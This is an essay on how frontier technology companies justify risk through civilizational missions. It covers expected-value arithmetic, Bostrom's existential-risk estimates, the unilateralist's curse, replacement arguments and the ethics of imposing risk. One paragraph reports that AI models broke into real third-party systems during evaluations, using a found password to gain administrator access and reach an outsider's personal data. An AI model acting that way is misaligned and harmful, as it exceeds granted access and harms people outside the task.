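# Civilizational Missions as a Justification for Risk in Frontier Technology Organizations

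## What does it mean to justify risk by a mission to protect civilization?

Some organizations that build dangerous technology have a civilizational mission, a stated purpose of protecting humanity as a whole. People who hold such a mission sometimes use it to defend decisions that would otherwise be hard to defend, such as releasing a product before testing is finished. The mission-based justification is the argument that a hazard or shortcut is acceptable because the project protects humanity's future. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb reasoned this way about the prospect of a German bomb. In 2026, people make this argument in spaceflight and artificial intelligence, and companies in both fields have included their missions in the documents they file before selling shares to the public.

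SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, filed such a document in June 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it aims to build what is needed "to make life multiplanetary", to learn "the true nature of the universe" and to carry "the light of consciousness to the stars". It later explains that settlements beyond Earth would allow humanity to survive if an asteroid, a volcanic eruption, a change in the Sun or a global war killed everyone on this planet. The company calls relying on one planet "a single point of failure" and says it "carries existential risk with a probability of one".

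An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count, even if it killed few. SpaceX's glossary has an entry for a civilization that harnesses the full energy of its star, but none for existential risk, and the looseness matters when it comes to that "probability of one". The company's own evidence is a non-zero chance of extinction-level events over millions of years. Given unlimited time, any danger with a steady yearly chance of striking becomes certain. Within the time that a company has to plan for, the same danger may be tiny. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the chance is one in ten million a year. Then extinction is close to certain over a hundred million years, and the chance over the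 next century is about one in a hundred thousand. The case for taking a risk this year looks very different depending on which of those numbers the reader has in mind. (Global war, also on SpaceX's list, has no such comfortable timescale.)

Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, have missions of similar scope. Both are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their day. SpaceX has also counted itself as one since February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. *Claude's Constitution*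 (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

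These missions differ greatly from SpaceX's. Asteroids would threaten the Earth even if SpaceX closed, whereas the danger that worries Anthropic comes from the kind of product it sells. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors this technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### The argument in premises

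A mission statement is not yet a justification. Nothing in the sentences quoted so far would tell an engineer whether to launch on Thursday. Getting from the mission to a particular decision takes several more steps, and in full the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity faces a long-term danger that is grave, perhaps existential.
2. The project will make that danger smaller.
3. Avoiding this particular hazard, or keeping this particular check, would slow or weaken the project.
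4. The protection lost in that way outweighs the harm that the hazard may do, or that the check might have caught.
5. It is permissible to cause or allow a smaller harm in order to prevent a much larger one.
6. So this hazard or shortcut is acceptable.

The hazard here is usually injuries, fallout, accidents or misuse that the project may cause soon. Premise 4 compares it with the distant danger, usually by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a hundred dollars, with nothing to lose or gain otherwise, has an expected value of minus ten dollars. The same calculation can be applied to human lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. With some eight billion people alive, a project that lowered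 the probability by one percentage point would save about eighty million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. By this measure, the benefit would outweigh the harm from most accidents that a company might cause this year.

The argument gets its force from the huge number in premise 1, which is also a reason for suspicion. That number is not evidence that the project reduces the danger, or that the project could not have managed without the hazard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to treating the danger as a fixed quantity. He rejects the picture of AI development as "a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. If that is right, premise 3 can count against taking the risk, because a shortcut weakens the project it was supposed to help when careful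 work is what reduces the danger.

Premise 5 is the ethical one, and people often accept versions of it in ordinary life. For example, vaccines cause rare injuries and prevent many more. But vaccines mostly protect the people who take them, and doctors see the results soon enough to notice a mistake. Efforts to prevent extinction give no such feedback, because if humanity is still here in fifty years, people will not be able to tell from that alone whether a given company helped.

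A mission can also support caution. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a willingness to be "very bold" for humanity's long-run good and an instruction to put the mission first, as "the final arbiter in our decisions". An employee could cite that instruction for holding a model back as easily as for releasing it, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Justifying risk is one use of a mission, and the premises of that justification need support in each case.

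### Four routes to the same conclusion

Companies support premises 2 and 3 in different ways, and different evidence would count against each.

The most direct claim is that the project itself removes a danger. SpaceX argues that a self-sustaining settlement on Mars could survive an asteroid that ended life on Earth. If the settlers needed regular supplies from Earth, the settlement would offer far less protection, because the same disaster would eventually kill them too.

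Another claim is the replacement argument, which holds that refusing to build a technology is pointless or harmful because someone worse will build it first. In its constitution, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers in the lead than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The bet depends on whether powerful AI is in fact coming regardless, and on Anthropic being right about who is careful. Amodei also makes a geopolitical version of the argument, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

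A third claim is that only builders can influence how the technology turns out. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic gave a more detailed argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those techniques change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will take large models to prove it. This argument is about access, so it would have some force even if every rival meant well. Anthropic conceded that this kind of safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, but it worried that "excessive caution" would leave the most careful researchers working on systems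 far behind the frontier. The company also hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a race to the top.

A final argument is that delay lets people die. If a treatment would save a hundred thousand people a year, releasing it a year late means a hundred thousand preventable deaths. Amodei comes close to making this argument. He started out as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would speed up the search for cures, and lists AI's "great benefits" among his reasons against a pause, though he does not estimate the deaths and argues in the same essay for going more slowly. The argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the mission-based justification because it concerns near-term, countable deaths and not an existential danger. If a long-term danger is grave enough to outweigh injuries this year, it should also outweigh the deaths from a year's delay to a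 cure. Anyone who appeals to both the long-term danger and the lives lost to delay has to explain how to weigh one against the other.

In practice, the claims are made together. Amodei rejects a pause in a single sentence that combines the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible. Combining them makes the position harder to refute, since a critic who rebuts one claim must still answer the others. It also makes it harder to tell which claim is meant to justify a particular hazard.

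### Taking a risk, imposing one, and skipping a check

Astronauts who board a rocket and investors who buy shares after reading the risk factors both know roughly what can go wrong and have chosen to accept it. Investors in Anthropic had a long list of risks to read. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, the owner of Facebook.

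Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus on those risks. The complaint has substance, because some of the hazards have already reached outsiders. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached the personal information of someone who was not part of the evaluations. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Uninsured losses would fall largely on whoever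 suffered them.

A defender of the mission can reply that outsiders benefit too, since everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction. Outsiders might therefore agree to the risk, but the organization can't assume that they do, just as a surgeon who is sure an operation will help still has to ask the patient.

A governance shortcut means skipping, weakening or delaying a safeguard such as a review, a disclosure, a test or a board's consent. It may hurt nobody, because the untested product may turn out to be fine, but it removes the chance for somebody else to discover that premise 4 was wrong. It is therefore odd to justify a shortcut by citing a mission, because the people making the argument are also removing a way to find out whether it is sound.

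Telling a safeguard from a waste of time is not always easy, though. SpaceX describes an internal method, "The Algorithm", whose early steps are "making the requirements less dumb" and deleting unnecessary processes, and it lists risk aversion alongside stagnation among the faults of the older space industry. Some requirements are dumb, but the person most inclined to find a requirement unnecessary is often the person it slows down. A company can also take a shortcut without choosing to. Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. A company that kept to its release schedule in those conditions would have weaker checks relative to its models' capabilities, even if it had not changed the checks themselves.

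### Sincere missions and cover

A mission is sincere if an organization's leaders would give up money, speed or power when the mission required it. It is a pretext if they would have acted the same way without it and mention humanity because it sounds better. Sincerity and pretext can mix in one person. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its expectation of rapid AI progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". Such a bias produces beliefs that are both convenient and sincere.

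The main difficulty for outsiders is that the same act often serves both the mission and commercial gain. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" comes from a belief in universal prosperity, but a company that wanted only to dominate its market might buy the same computers. The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, treated the principles as also a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. SpaceX's filing has the same ambiguity. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* that, alongside its mission, the company claims the largest potential market in human history, with $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion in AI. Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the filing. The finance professor Jay Ritter fears that Starlink's profits "may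 be squandered on sending people to Mars", a fear that takes the mission to be sincere. Zitelmann (2026), who quotes Ritter in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, finds the fear absurd because he thinks Musk will take any opportunity to make money.

Changes in a mission statement's wording are weak evidence that an organization's priorities have changed. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI cut its official statement to a single sentence in 2024 and dropped any mention of safety. In a separate note, Willison (2026) traced Anthropic's legal purpose from "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to later wording about long-term benefit. Such edits may reflect new priorities or only a lawyer's preference for brevity. Wording also depends on the audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic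 Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic used commercial language to sound like a normal company, playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Choices that lose a company money are better evidence that it is sincere about its mission. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Few companies would give up such a large customer for show. But the refusal also benefits Anthropic, since Amodei reports that many recruits join because of its responsible practices.

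The most telling evidence that a company's mission is sincere would be a promise to let a rival build AGI first, and OpenAI's Charter contains one. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A company that used its mission purely as cover would have good reason to break that promise. But OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge of which rivals qualify, and Altman did not repeat the clause when he restated the mission in April 2026.

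## When do the numbers favor accepting a hazard now to reduce a larger one later?

Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom make the comparison between harm now and protection later look hopelessly lopsided.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10²³ people, based on about ten trillion stars with ten billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

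Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety over speed, although at first it seems to support building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a negligible fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

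A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) showed that the argument works without any settlement of space. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation, far more than any industrial accident has killed. By the same arithmetic, a project that is certain to kill a thousand people breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion.

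The arithmetic depends on the assumptions that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, that the value of lives adds up, and that creating happy people is good in the same way as saving existing ones. Many philosophers reject the last assumption. Bostrom himself offered "maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe" only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the rule even for readers who care mostly about the far future, arguing that many other ways of improving that future have comparable expected value.

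### When the project could cause the catastrophe

In Bostrom's calculation, the huge number of possible future lives far outweighs injuries and fallout because it counts only in favor of the project. If a project could itself cause an existential catastrophe, the same number also counts against it.

Let V be the value of humanity's future, g the amount by which the project lowers existential risk, a the existential risk it adds, and h the ordinary harm it does. The net benefit is (g − a) × V − h. If V is 10¹⁶ lives, h hardly matters unless g and a are almost equal, so the sign of the net benefit depends mainly on whether g is larger than a. Doubling V doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss, so the size of V can't show whether the project is worth its risk.

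A rocket company whose worst accident would destroy a launch site can use the lopsided version of the argument if it can show that g is above zero. For asteroids and volcanoes, g will be tiny this century because the risk is extremely small by Bostrom's account. A company that warns investors that its own kind of product might cause human extinction has to compare one extinction risk with another.

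### If only people alive now count

The recommendation to wait changes if the calculation excludes future generations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits of new technology arrive.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for AI far beyond human ability. The paper compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the technology has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

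That figure compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumed that safety would improve during a delay, the best choice was often to wait, typically for less than ten years, though launching immediately was better when the starting risk was low. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be about 33% under the same formula.

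An average can also hide the most likely outcome. A gamble with a 90% chance of killing everyone can still raise expected lifespan from 40 years to 140. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Under less extreme assumptions, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* still found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more. If that is right, the acceptable risk depends on who calculates it, and whether everyone else has consented is a separate question.

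### A model of whether to enter

The replacement argument rests on the assumption that somebody will build the technology. A small model with invented numbers shows what else must be true for a newcomer to reduce the danger.

Suppose that the first developer to succeed determines what happens to humanity. The probability of an existential catastrophe is 20% if an existing developer succeeds first and 10% if a more careful newcomer does. The newcomer has a 30% chance of succeeding first, so its entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%.

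But another competitor also speeds up development by attracting money and staff to the field, which leaves everyone less time for safety research. Entry helps only if the added risk, *a*, is less than 3 points.

The answer depends heavily on how accurately the newcomer estimates its own risk. If that risk is really 15%, the gain falls to 0.3 × (20% − 15%) = 1.5 percentage points. An added risk of 2 points would then outweigh the gain and the newcomer would do net harm, whereas the first newcomer would still have done some good.

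The newcomer's influence on rivals can matter as much as its own care, because rivals still win 70% of the time. If they copy enough of its practices to lower their risk from 20% to 18%, the world gains another 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points. Anthropic hopes for this effect from a "race to the top." If rivals instead respond by hurrying, and their risk rises to 22%, the world loses 1.4 of the original 3 points.

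| Assumptions | Gain before subtracting a |
|---|---|
| Newcomer's risk 10%, rivals' 20%, newcomer first 30% of the time | 3.0 points |
| Newcomer's risk is 15% | 1.5 points |
| Newcomer's risk is 10%, rivals improve to 18% | 4.4 points |
| Newcomer's risk is 15%, rivals improve to 18% | 2.9 points |
| Newcomer's risk is 10%, rivals worsen to 22% | 1.6 points |

The model also applies to governance shortcuts. Suppose that skipping a round of tests would raise the newcomer's chance of winning from 30% to 35%. If its own risk stayed at 10%, the gain would rise from 3 points to 3.5. But if the missing tests raised that risk to 12%, the gain would fall to 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 points. In this example, the shortcut does harm if it adds more than about 1.4 points to the newcomer's own risk, even before counting any effect on rivals.

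This calculation compares entry only with doing nothing, which makes entry look better than it should. The same people might have worked on safety elsewhere or pressed for regulation. If doing so could have lowered the rivals' risk by 1 point, the gain from entry, after subtracting a, would have to exceed 1 point.

### Why the most optimistic group acts

Even a company that weighs the two hazards honestly should worry if it is the one that concludes in favor of going ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models several groups that can each take the same step alone. Every group wants to serve the common good, and each estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, most groups will see that, but one mistaken group is enough to cause the harm.

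If each of N independent groups has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error in each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This doesn't require greed, and the group that acts may have reasoned as carefully as the others but reached the highest estimate of the step's value. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is the person most likely to have overestimated what the prize is worth.

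One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The 65% depends on the errors being independent. If all ten groups had learned from the same teachers and always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone acted would be 10%, but all ten would then be wrong together, and consulting the others would not help. The model also fits best where one actor's decision determines the outcome. When several AI companies are already building, a newcomer changes the existing risk, and the curse applies to its estimate of that change. The companies that enter will tend to be those that most overrate their own safety or their influence on rivals.

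Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias toward action. Groups can pool their evidence or take a majority vote. A group that can't consult the others can ask what it should believe if all of them have considered the same step and declined. In one worked example, a lone group should act if it estimates that the step's value is above zero, while each of four groups should act only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation of the error above zero. A newcomer that believes it would cut the risk by 3 points should therefore discount that figure before relying on it.

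One objection to deferring to the majority is that progress often comes from people who ignored it. "The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. The paper argues that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. It also accepts that a society too deferential to authority may benefit from some unilateral action. But deference does not seem to be the main fault of an industry in which founders leave one company to start another.

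### Estimates that nobody can check

Using the entry model requires four or five probabilities, and a developer could not determine by experiment whether its chance of causing extinction is 10% or 15%. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that the usual estimates of total existential risk this century, between 10% and 20%, rely heavily on subjective judgment. He argued that people still have to decide, and that a cave that might contain a hungry lion is unsafe for practical purposes even if they have no statistics on lions.

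That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a much weaker reason to support a particular project, because it is also uncertain whether the project would reduce the danger or increase it. A low estimate of a project's own risk deserves special suspicion. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that their device destroys civilization, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the calculation.

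Experts do make such mistakes about things they have studied closely. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). They could at least measure the result and correct their theory.

The entry model can help identify the claims the argument depends on. If a company's case fails when its own risk is 15%, the company should not proceed on a guess of 10% unless it has a good reason to rule out 15%.

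### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value has another uncomfortable consequence, which philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that, however tiny the probability, a chance of a large enough prize is better than the certainty of a modest good. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favors the research, and would still favor it if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

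Most people find this absurd, and some theorists avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping how much any outcome can count. Wilkinson thinks these solutions are worse than the problem. Someone who starts with a certain good could be offered a slightly lower probability of a vastly larger one. That trade looks reasonable, and so does each one after it, but enough of them leave only a tiny chance of an immense good. To avoid that result, the chooser must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability for any improvement, however great. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million.

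According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney favors a middle position, permissivism, on which a reasonable person may have preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

A 10% chance of extinction is worth worrying about, and a 3-percentage-point reduction in it is valuable, however this dispute is settled. The dispute matters when an organization defends a single launch or skipped review by saying it very slightly improves humanity's chance of survival. By Bostrom's arithmetic, raising that chance by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives, a figure a manager could use to excuse nearly anything.

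*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what people alive today would pay for their own safety, already supports more government spending to prevent catastrophes, including extinction.

### Is the future as valuable as the argument assumes?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and the equal worth of future lives, but still thinks the numbers are far too large. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a world in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century's risk is then v × (1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, because it faces the same danger again each century.

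In this model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction f is worth f × v, so removing the risk completely gains only one century's worth of value. With the same billion people as in Bostrom's example and a risk of 20% per century, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth about 50 lives instead of Bostrom's hundred million, so it would not justify many accidents.

The conclusion is a problem for anyone who claims both that the danger is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The two claims are consistent if humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk for ages afterwards. Thorstad calculates that if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. The value falls to 3 centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries,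 and to a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is larger than it appears. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the 20% that many writers assume for this century. Removing one danger also achieves less when others remain, since the people saved may die of something else. When Thorstad added a background risk of 20% per century to one estimate of the value of preventing engineered pandemics, the cost of saving a year of life rose from $0.13–$5 to $50–$200.

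AI is the hardest case for this critique. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* centers a reply on that possibility. The arrival of superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces once, and a benign system might then suppress the other dangers. But it would have to keep suppressing them more or less permanently. That is a far stronger claim than saying one company's product will be safer than its rival's.

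Richard Yetter-Chappell replies more generally in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a model with low stakes settles little even if it deserves 99% confidence. A 1% chance that Bostrom's figures are right would make the 10⁻⁸ reduction worth a million lives, against the 50 in Thorstad's model. On the blog *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects to assigning such a probability to a bold claim without substantial evidence. Yetter-Chappell is right about how expected value works, but a claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability just because someone finds it hard to rule out.

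The reply also has an exception for cases where the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, such as a project that could itself end humanity. Anyone who counts a 1% chance that the project secures humanity's next billion years also has to count a 1% chance that it ends humanity.

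## Does "someone worse will build it" make it right to build it?

A newcomer may be wrong to build even if building would lower the total risk, as can happen in the entry model. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this problem in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on anyway and the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research with more zeal.

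Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness results, so they would tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams concluded that this answer "would be wrong". If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so how George spends his working life can depend on a stranger's enthusiasm for weapons. George would have to treat his opposition to weapons as one preference among many, to drop whenever doing so would produce more happiness. Williams called this an attack on his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions. His objection was not that George would feel guilty, since a utilitarian could count that guilt as lost happiness.

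Integrity doesn't always outweigh consequences, though. In another of Williams's cases, a traveler named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, and suggested that it might matter whether the people in danger are in front of the person deciding or are "hypothetical, or future, or merely elsewhere". A company with a civilizational mission claims even larger stakes than Jim's, but most of the people it hopes to save are as remote as the victims of George's laboratory. Jim also knows what the captives want, because they are begging him to accept.

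The integrity argument is weak against a founder who has always wanted to build the technology, since building it doesn't go against their convictions. It is more useful to an employee with doubts. George is also supposed to know that the rival would be worse, but everything he knows about the rival comes from the man recruiting him.

### When replacement is an excuse

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He describes a scientist who wishes that nobody researched chemical weapons but takes the job because somebody else would. Glover noted that if this excuse always worked, it would also excuse a hired killer, since somebody else would take that job too.

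Glover thought the usual reply, "What if everyone did the same?", did not help, because a full description of the act must include the fact that another qualified scientist would take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the research would go ahead just as it would have anyway.

Glover thought the excuse more often fails because of side effects. The scientist who takes the job might otherwise have done something useful, while the rival might not have. A refusal on principle can make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Someone who takes the job in order to do it badly has to deceive an employer every day, and may start to deceive people outside work too. Choices can also set off what Glover called a spiral, as in a run on a currency, when each person who sells gives others a reason to sell.

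Glover accepted the excuse when the side effects were too weak to change the overall judgment. His example was an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. He contrasted such people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal others would have noticed. A leading AI company is much closer to Russell's position, because its decisions affect where investors put their money and what rivals think they can get away with. A rival might also have taken longer to build the same system. If it would have finished three years later, the company has used up three years that could have gone into safety research.

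Glover treated small contributions to a shared harm separately. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch.

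The same reasoning applies to speeding up a dangerous technology. Suppose a hundred companies each bring its arrival forward by eighteen days. Nobody could detect one company's effect, but together they remove almost five years of time to prepare. A company could excuse its eighteen days by saying that someone else would have caused them only if another company would have taken its place and had the same effect. In a growing industry, the company may instead be adding its eighteen days to those of companies that would have been there anyway.

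### Risk to people who have not agreed

George's story leaves out the people the weapons might kill. Suppose a project adds a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for everyone on Earth, and its builders claim it will remove another danger that has a 1-in-100 chance of killing each person.

A consequentialist who maximizes expected value would approve the project. If the builders' claim is true, then with eight billion people alive, the project causes eight million deaths in expectation and prevents eighty million. If the project does nothing useful when the claim is false, it still prevents more deaths than it causes in expectation, provided the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true.

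This calculation leaves out whether anyone agreed to the risk. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians see no moral difference between running a serious risk for some gain and making another person run it for the same gain. They are also indifferent to how the risk is spread. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the calculation favors exposing the one person.

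On a rights view, people can have a complaint even if they are not harmed. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty and the man never finds out, but the player has still violated his rights. But making toast also adds a minute risk of a fire that kills the neighbors. Permitting any risk below some threshold would allow toast, but it would also allow Russian roulette with a gun picked at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of them loaded, which still seems outrageous.

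Smith also discusses David McCarthy's view that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that strong enough reasons can justify the infringement. For instance, a person who will die without a drug may take it from someone else's stockpile if there is no time to ask. On this view, the project infringes the rights of eight billion people by imposing a one-in-a-thousand risk on them, which is high by any ordinary standard. Removing a danger ten times as large is a far better reason than wanting toast, so McCarthy's view might permit the project. But unlike the person who needed the drug, a company with a ten-year plan has time to get permission.

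Contractualism, a third approach, requires that an act be justifiable to each person separately, so small benefits to many people cannot be added up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Johann Frick's ex ante version bases this justification on each person's prospects before the act. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates it with a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyze one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the safer one. Frick's view recommends the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, even though about a thousand children will die.

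By the same standard, the project is acceptable if its builders are right, since everyone's chance of death falls by nine in a thousand. The standard requires a reason that each person could accept, not their actual consent. The verdict changes if the added risk falls entirely on one person in fifty. The consequentialist's total stays the same, but each person in that group takes on an extra 5% chance of death in exchange for a reduction of one percentage point. Their complaint against the project is stronger than anyone else's complaint against abandoning it.

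Rüger's main objection concerns victims whom nobody can identify. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in boxes and will either kill one of them or leave the other twenty-five with lasting but fairly minor injuries. If the boxes are transparent, contractualists spare the one who would die. If they are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain kills one, and Frick's view allows that death. Rüger sees no reason why being able to see into the boxes should matter. The objection is also a problem for organizations, since a company could keep its justification by not finding out who will be hurt. Frick excuses ignorance only when learning more would be more burdensome than anyone could reasonably expect, so he would not excuse a company that skipped an easy test.

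All three views depend on the builders' claim. If an outsider gives that claim a 5% chance of being true, the project adds a 1-in-1,000 risk for an expected reduction of 1 in 2,000, so by that person's own estimate it adds more risk than it removes.

### Why someone who counts consequences might follow rules

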